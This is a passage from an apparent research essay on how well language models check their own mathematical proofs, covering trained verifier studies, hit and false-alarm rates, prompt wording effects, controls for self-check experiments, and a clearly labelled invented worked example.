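During training, the student writes the feedback and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token, so the student learns to recover from its own wording instead of only copying the teacher's. A further reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student works without the reference.

The method assumes that a reference solution helps the teacher find flaws. Earlier experiments give this mixed support, since reference solutions hardly changed the verdicts Dekoninck and colleagues collected. But Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, on problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher also had to explain what was wrong, and a reference may help more with that than with giving a verdict alone.

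The problems came from competition mathematics and had final answers that a program could check, so they did not test complete proofs. A problem counted as "Hard" if Qwen3-8B solved it in some, but fewer than 20%, of its attempts, and as "Hardest" if all 32 attempts failed. With the trained verifier in a loop of up to 20 rounds, the unchanged generator scored 27.4% on the Hard problems, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier.

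Part of this gain came from better explanations. In one experiment, the researchers supplied the correct verdict in every round and varied only the feedback. Untrained feedback raised accuracy on the Hard problems by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect. Trained feedback added another 3.2 points. Telling a model what is wrong with its attempt therefore helps more than telling it only that the attempt is wrong.

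Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding a verifier with ratings from a meta-verifier, as Shao and colleagues had, but saw little effect. They had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and their model was far smaller, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

In the most relevant experiment, Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator, starting with a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. They put it in a loop with the trained verifier and rewarded it when the final answer was correct. Then they removed the verifier and measured pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Pass@1 rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

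The reward did not directly favour a better first attempt, since the generator could have relied on the verifier to correct it later. Training the generator to respond to criticism apparently also reduced its need for that criticism.

### A hidden ability or a new one

One explanation is that the generator already had the ability and learned to use it without prompting. Another is that the training gave it a new ability. To distinguish them, we can test what the generator could do before this training with a good prompt and enough computation.

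Before the training, the generator's first attempts were right 23.7% of the time, averaged over the Hard and Hardest problems. Up to 20 rounds of checking and revision, without reference solutions, raised this to 30.4%. After the training, the generator did about as well on its first attempt, at 31.2%. This is what we would expect if training had taught it to do on the first attempt what it could already do through revision, although the two averages could come from solving different problems.

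Another comparison supports this. When the generator trained in a loop with its own feedback instead of the trained verifier's, its first attempts reached 29.8%, about four fifths of the full improvement, with no reference solution at any stage. But the generator still received a reward for correct final answers, which carries information about which criticisms were worth following. A model checking its own proof does not have that reward.

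Solving the Hardest problems is not clear evidence of a new ability, because Qwen3-8B could probably solve some of them occasionally from the start. It had failed on all of them in 32 attempts, but a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail 32 times in a row about one time in five.

The newest evidence comes from NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system uses three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first is the unchanged general release. The second was trained on proofs, revisions and reviews written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The third was trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was like DeepSeekMath-V2's but left out the part for self-assessment, so it depended only on the quality of the proof.

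Each version also worked alone on 30 other problems, writing, checking and revising its proofs in a loop of up to eight rounds. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the final proofs. The unchanged version earned 162 of 210 points, the version that had learned from DeepSeek's model earned 165, and the one trained by reinforcement learning earned 180. So with a loop and a large compute budget, the unchanged model earned most of the points that the trained ones did.

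Training made some problems easier to solve. In the first round, the two trained versions together produced accepted proofs for 18 problems, including five that only the version taught by DeepSeek's model solved. With twice as many attempts, the other trained version solved just one of those five. The unchanged version solved no problems beyond those 18 in that round.

Moshkov and colleagues also compared the versions as checkers, on 300 proofs that the jury had graded. Each checked a proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favourable. The table gives their hit rates and false-alarm rates, along with two ways of combining the trained versions:

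| Checker | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged version | 68.4% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Version taught by DeepSeek's model | 95.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 verdicts favourable | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 favourable | 74.6% | 30.9% |

The trained versions rejected far more flawed proofs, but they also rejected most of the sound ones. With the looser rule in the last row, they performed much like the unchanged version. Training seems to have made them stricter more than it made them better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. Strictness is useful in a loop, because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection only delays it. A user with one proof and one rejection would learn much less from the stricter checkers.

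The system's combined panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of them. Of the other two, one lost a point for a minor formality. The other got no points because it relied on a symmetry that does not hold, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each of the three versions had checked that proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

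## How to score the test and which controls it needs

A checker that rejects every proof will reject every flawed one, so a report that a model found the flaw in its own proof means little until we know how often the same model, with the same prompt, objects to sound proofs.

### What a rejection is worth

For a checker with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the strength of a rejection as evidence is the likelihood ratio,

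h / f.

To update on a rejection, we multiply the odds that the proof is flawed by this ratio. Suppose a model rejects 87 of 100 flawed proofs and 60 of 100 sound ones. The ratio is 87/60, or 1.45. If we thought the proof had an even chance of being flawed, a rejection raises that chance to only 59%. If the model rejected only 5 of 100 sound proofs, the ratio would be 17.4 and the chance would rise to about 95%.

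In a self-check, we often already know that the proof is flawed and want to know whether the checker responded to the flaw. We can use the same two rates to estimate how often it did. If the flawed proofs otherwise resemble the sound ones, about 60 of the 87 rejections would have happened without any flaw, and the flaw caused the other 27, or 31%.

Real checkers can be this bad. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested Ministral-3-14B, a small open model, on solutions to mathematics problems. The model rejected 96.9% of the flawed solutions and 69.1% of the sound ones, a ratio of 1.4, compared with about 6.6 for GPT-5 on the *Hard2Verify* solutions. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 simply wrong. In one, the model agreed that the calculation was correct but still rejected the step.

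A hit rate can rise because a checker has become better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones, or because it has become quicker to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the checker separates the two kinds of proof, and the criterion c how much evidence it needs before it objects. Rates of 87% and 60% give d′ ≈ 0.9 and c ≈ −0.7, which describes a trigger-happy checker with little ability to discriminate. Rates of 87% and 5% give d′ ≈ 2.8 and c ≈ 0.3.

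A model's criterion for reporting an error shifts easily. An instruction to be lenient lowered Ministral's false-alarm rate by about 14 percentage points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also found that a model raised fewer false alarms when its context already contained a finished check and repair of a different solution. This held for all three models and all five wordings they tested, with no detectable change in d′. A second check in the same conversation therefore can't be treated as equivalent to the first.

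### Questions that give the answer away

If every proof in a test is flawed, a model can get a perfect score by always objecting. The study of snowballing hallucinations has this weakness, because every claim it checked was false. An easy fix is to include true claims as well. For example, along with asking whether 13 divides 9677, which it does not, one can ask whether it divides 9685, which it does.

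A well-known test of ChatGPT went wrong in the same way. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months …*, reported a Stanford finding that ChatGPT's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime had fallen from 98% to 2%, but every number in the test was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a retest that added 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so much of the apparent drop was a change in which answer the model guessed.

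*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant of the mathematics benchmark BrokenArXiv that avoids the problem. It gives each model 56 true statements from research papers, along with a version of each that has been altered to be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones correctly. The model was biased towards calling statements true, so a test with only false statements would have understated how well it could tell true from false.

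The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. "Where is the error?" implies that there is one, so the checker doesn't have to notice that the proof is flawed. A prompt can suggest an error even if it allows the answer "none". Pandit and colleagues used two prompts on the same 42 sound solutions. One asked for a verdict on every step, and the other asked for the first incorrect step, or −1 if all were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with eight solutions under the first prompt and 20 under the second. The count rose from six to nine for GPT-5 and from one to eight for Claude Sonnet 4, but fell from eight to six for GPT-5-mini. The second prompt also did not require a verdict on each step, which may explain part of the difference.

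*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) uses a design that helps separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the model's ability. It presents each problem in a sound version, a version with a false premise, and the false version with an explicit instruction to look for errors. A fourth version, the sound problem with the same instruction, would show how many false alarms the instruction causes.

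### Checking more than once

Suppose a checker catches a certain flaw 30% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, it catches the flaw at least once in five tries with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

But false alarms accumulate too. A checker that wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time does so at least once in five tries with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The likelihood ratio is 6 for a single check and about 3.7 for "at least one rejection in five". Repeating the check makes it much more likely to catch the flaw, but makes a rejection weaker evidence that the flaw is real. If we require at least two rejections out of five, the check rejects 47% of flawed proofs and 2.3% of correct ones, and the ratio rises to about 21. Someone who reruns a check until it finds a flaw and then reports only the last run leaves out the number of runs, which readers need to judge the evidence.

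Repeated verdicts on the same proof are not fully independent. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems and accepted seven. If GPT-5 had the same chance of catching each flawed proof, a majority vote over five judgements would have accepted only about one of the 48. Voting did not solve the problem, so some flaws must be much harder for GPT-5 to see than others. False alarms also recur. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the baseline checkers kept flagging certain sound proofs regardless of random sampling, often because of standard notation.

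Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, turned "reject if any check finds a flaw" into a method. They compared three versions:

- Simple: the model checks the whole proof several times in parallel.
- Vertical: the model sees the whole proof each time but checks only one short chunk of it.
- Progressive: the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw.

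The method assumes that a check rarely finds a real error and even more rarely invents a convincing one. A majority vote discards a real error if only a minority of the checks find it. If each check has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, a majority of five will catch it only 16% of the time. In the experiments, majority voting made almost no difference, while the simple pessimistic rule kept improving with more checks.

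On 1,000 olympiad-style proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the sound proofs, and its combined score implies that it rejected about 66% of the flawed ones. The progressive version rejected 81.6% of the flawed proofs but accepted only 85.0% of the sound ones, so its likelihood ratio was lower, about 5.4 compared with 8.0. This trade-off is expected from the arithmetic, and a similar one appeared on BIG-Bench Mistake, where prompts that asked for more verdicts also produced more false alarms.

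Some of these apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's rejections of supposedly sound proofs and judged that ten were based on a critical error the original graders had missed, six on a minor error, and four on no real error. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were nonsense. An expert should therefore reread any supposedly sound proof that a strong checker rejects before counting the rejection as a false alarm.

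They also used the method in a loop that writes and revises proofs. On the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 when it answered directly, 17 with twelve parallel checks per round, and 22 with progressive checks. Each score comes from a single run. The loop with parallel checks used about ten times as many tokens as the direct answers, and the loop with progressive checks used about eight times as many. The gains show what the model could do with those larger budgets, but not whether it could have scored higher within the original one.

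### The controls

A check that is meant to show whether an error was avoidable needs seven controls:

1. Mix sound proofs with the flawed ones, including a repaired copy of the proof in question. Ten are too few. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected none of ten sound proofs in the Lemmata tests, but a checker with a false-alarm rate of 26% would do as well about one time in 20. With 50 sound proofs and no false alarms, the corresponding limit is 6%.
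2. Use neutral wording, and start a new conversation for every check. The basic prompt of Huang and colleagues asks the model to verify whether the solution is correct, allows "true" or "false", and states that small, easily fixed slips do not count.
3. Ask the checker to name the flaw, and compare its answer with one that an expert wrote down beforehand.
4. Include proofs by other models.
5. Give the checking run no more tokens than the writing run had.
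6. Have the model attempt the problem afresh with that same budget, many times.
7. Repeat the check with the original reasoning trace restored.

The third control can provide evidence that the verdict alone would not, because a model that objects too often may still recognise a particular flaw. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of the good recommendations, so its rejections were nearly worthless as verdicts. Yet across the five models, 98% of the rejections of bad recommendations named a requirement that the restaurant violated.

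A checker that lists ten objections may include the right one by luck, so only the one it ranks as most serious should count. Barkallah and colleagues score their checkers on precision as well as recall, so that invented errors lower the score. They also warn that an objection missing from the answer key may point to a real error nobody had recorded. DeepSeek's meta-verifier automates part of this scoring, but someone still has to check its judgements.

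Including proofs by other models tests whether the checker judges its own work differently. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. A false-alarm rate measured on other models' proofs may therefore be higher than the rate on the checker's own proofs.

Controls five and six deal with computation. Twelve parallel checks by GPT-5-mini take twelve times as much computation as one, and a proof written with twelve times the computation might not have contained the flaw. The fresh attempts show how well the model would have done if it had used the checking tokens to write a new proof instead, and how consistently it makes the same mistake.

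Restoring the trace can test whether the model's own working had misled it, but only if you also restore the traces for the sound proofs. In the restaurant experiment, adding a detailed account of how the assistant had verified its choice raised Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarms from 58% to 96%. These accounts came from templates, not real reasoning traces, but they show that extra text about the work can make a checker more suspicious, whereas the hypothesis about proofs is that the trace makes it more trusting.

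### Four outcomes

The check shows whether the model sees the flaw. To find out whether it can do the mathematics at that point, we pose the step alone. We give the model what the proof has established and what it needs next, and ask it to prove the claim or say that it does not follow. There are then four possible outcomes:

| Check of the whole proof | Step posed alone | What "could have avoided the error" may mean |
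|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | Done correctly | The model could have recognised the flaw and withheld the proof. It could also have written a better step, if a prompt that doesn't single out the step elicits one. |
| Finds the flaw | Not done | The model could have recognised the flaw and withheld the proof. Nothing suggests that it could have repaired it. |
| Misses the flaw | Done correctly | The model could have written a better step if something had directed it there. Nothing suggests that it could have recognised the flaw unprompted. |
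| Misses the flaw | Not done | No support for any of the four meanings, but no proof of a capability limit either. |

The first two rows apply only if the false-alarm rate is low and the model names the flaw correctly. None of the outcomes supports the claim that the model could have written a correct proof, because the rest of the proof may contain other obstacles. Supporting that claim requires the fresh attempts. The Putnam example belongs in the third row, since o3-mini-high solved the case n = 2 when asked but gave full marks to a proof that omitted it.

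A missed flaw does not prove a capability limit, because a check uses only one prompt and one budget, and the model may also miss the flaw by chance.

The choice of prompt can matter a great deal. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model gpt-oss-120b missed flaws in olympiad proofs. It sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself without noticing that the proof lacked one. The researchers had a coding agent search for general prompts that would prevent these failures. One prompt has the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was not trivial, so the model's habit of filling gaps helps it detect them.

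With the strictest prompt, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. With at least one of twelve prompts, it found the right error in 137. So the model was capable of finding at least 29 of the 32 errors it missed with the strictest prompt. The agent had refined the prompts on these same proofs, but the prompts also worked with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which rejected 137 of the proofs and named the recorded error in about 85% of those.

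The twelve prompts are a way to look for hidden ability, but not a good way to judge a proof, because individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. Naik and colleagues also found that a strict step-by-step grading prompt brought the miss rate of most models close to zero. They point out that a low miss rate alone cannot show whether a model found the errors or simply rejected most proofs. That prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, where balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate for sound proofs and the rejection rate for flawed ones.

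### An invented case

The following case is invented, including all the numbers, and the mathematics is much easier than anything a current model would get wrong. A model has to prove that 30 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n. It writes the expression as

(n − 1) · n · (n + 1) · (n² + 1)

and argues that among three consecutive integers, one is divisible by 2, one by 3 and one by 5. The claim about 5 is false, as 1, 2, 3 shows. The statement itself is true, because when n leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 5, the factor n² + 1 is divisible by 5.

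An expert records the flaw before any check takes place. The writing run used 8,000 tokens, so every later run gets at most 8,000.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 50 other flawed proofs by the model | 40 rejected, 32 of them for the expert's reason |
| 50 sound proofs by the model | 5 rejected |
| 50 flawed and 50 sound proofs by another model | 41 and 6 rejected |
| This proof, 20 checks | 16 rejections, 15 of which name the claim about 5 |
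| Repaired copy of this proof, 20 checks | 2 rejections |
| This proof with its trace restored, 20 checks | 6 rejections |
| The 50 sound proofs with their traces restored | 4 rejected |
| 20 fresh attempts with the original prompt | 6 sound proofs, 14 with the same false claim |
| The step posed alone, 20 times | 20 correct arguments |
| 20 fresh attempts with the added instruction "test general claims on small cases" | 17 sound proofs |

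The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 10%, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 8. The rates are similar for the other model's proofs, so there is no sign that the checker favours its own work. The checker nearly always names the right claim in this proof and rarely objects to the repaired copy, so it is responding to the flaw. This case belongs in the first row of the table of outcomes.

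With the trace restored, the model rejects the flawed proof six times instead of 16, while its false alarms on sound proofs hardly change. The trace therefore seems to keep the model from noticing this flaw. The false claim also appears in 14 of 20 fresh attempts, so the error is systematic, and running the original prompt again would usually have failed.

The last result shows that the model could have avoided the error in the strongest sense, by writing a correct proof in a single answer. An instruction that anyone could have written without knowing about the flaw produces a sound proof in 17 of 20 attempts, within the original budget. If the instruction had left the number of sound proofs at six, the same successful self-check would have supported only the weaker conclusion that the model could have withheld the proof after a separate check, and that a workflow that passed the criticism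 back to it might have repaired the step.
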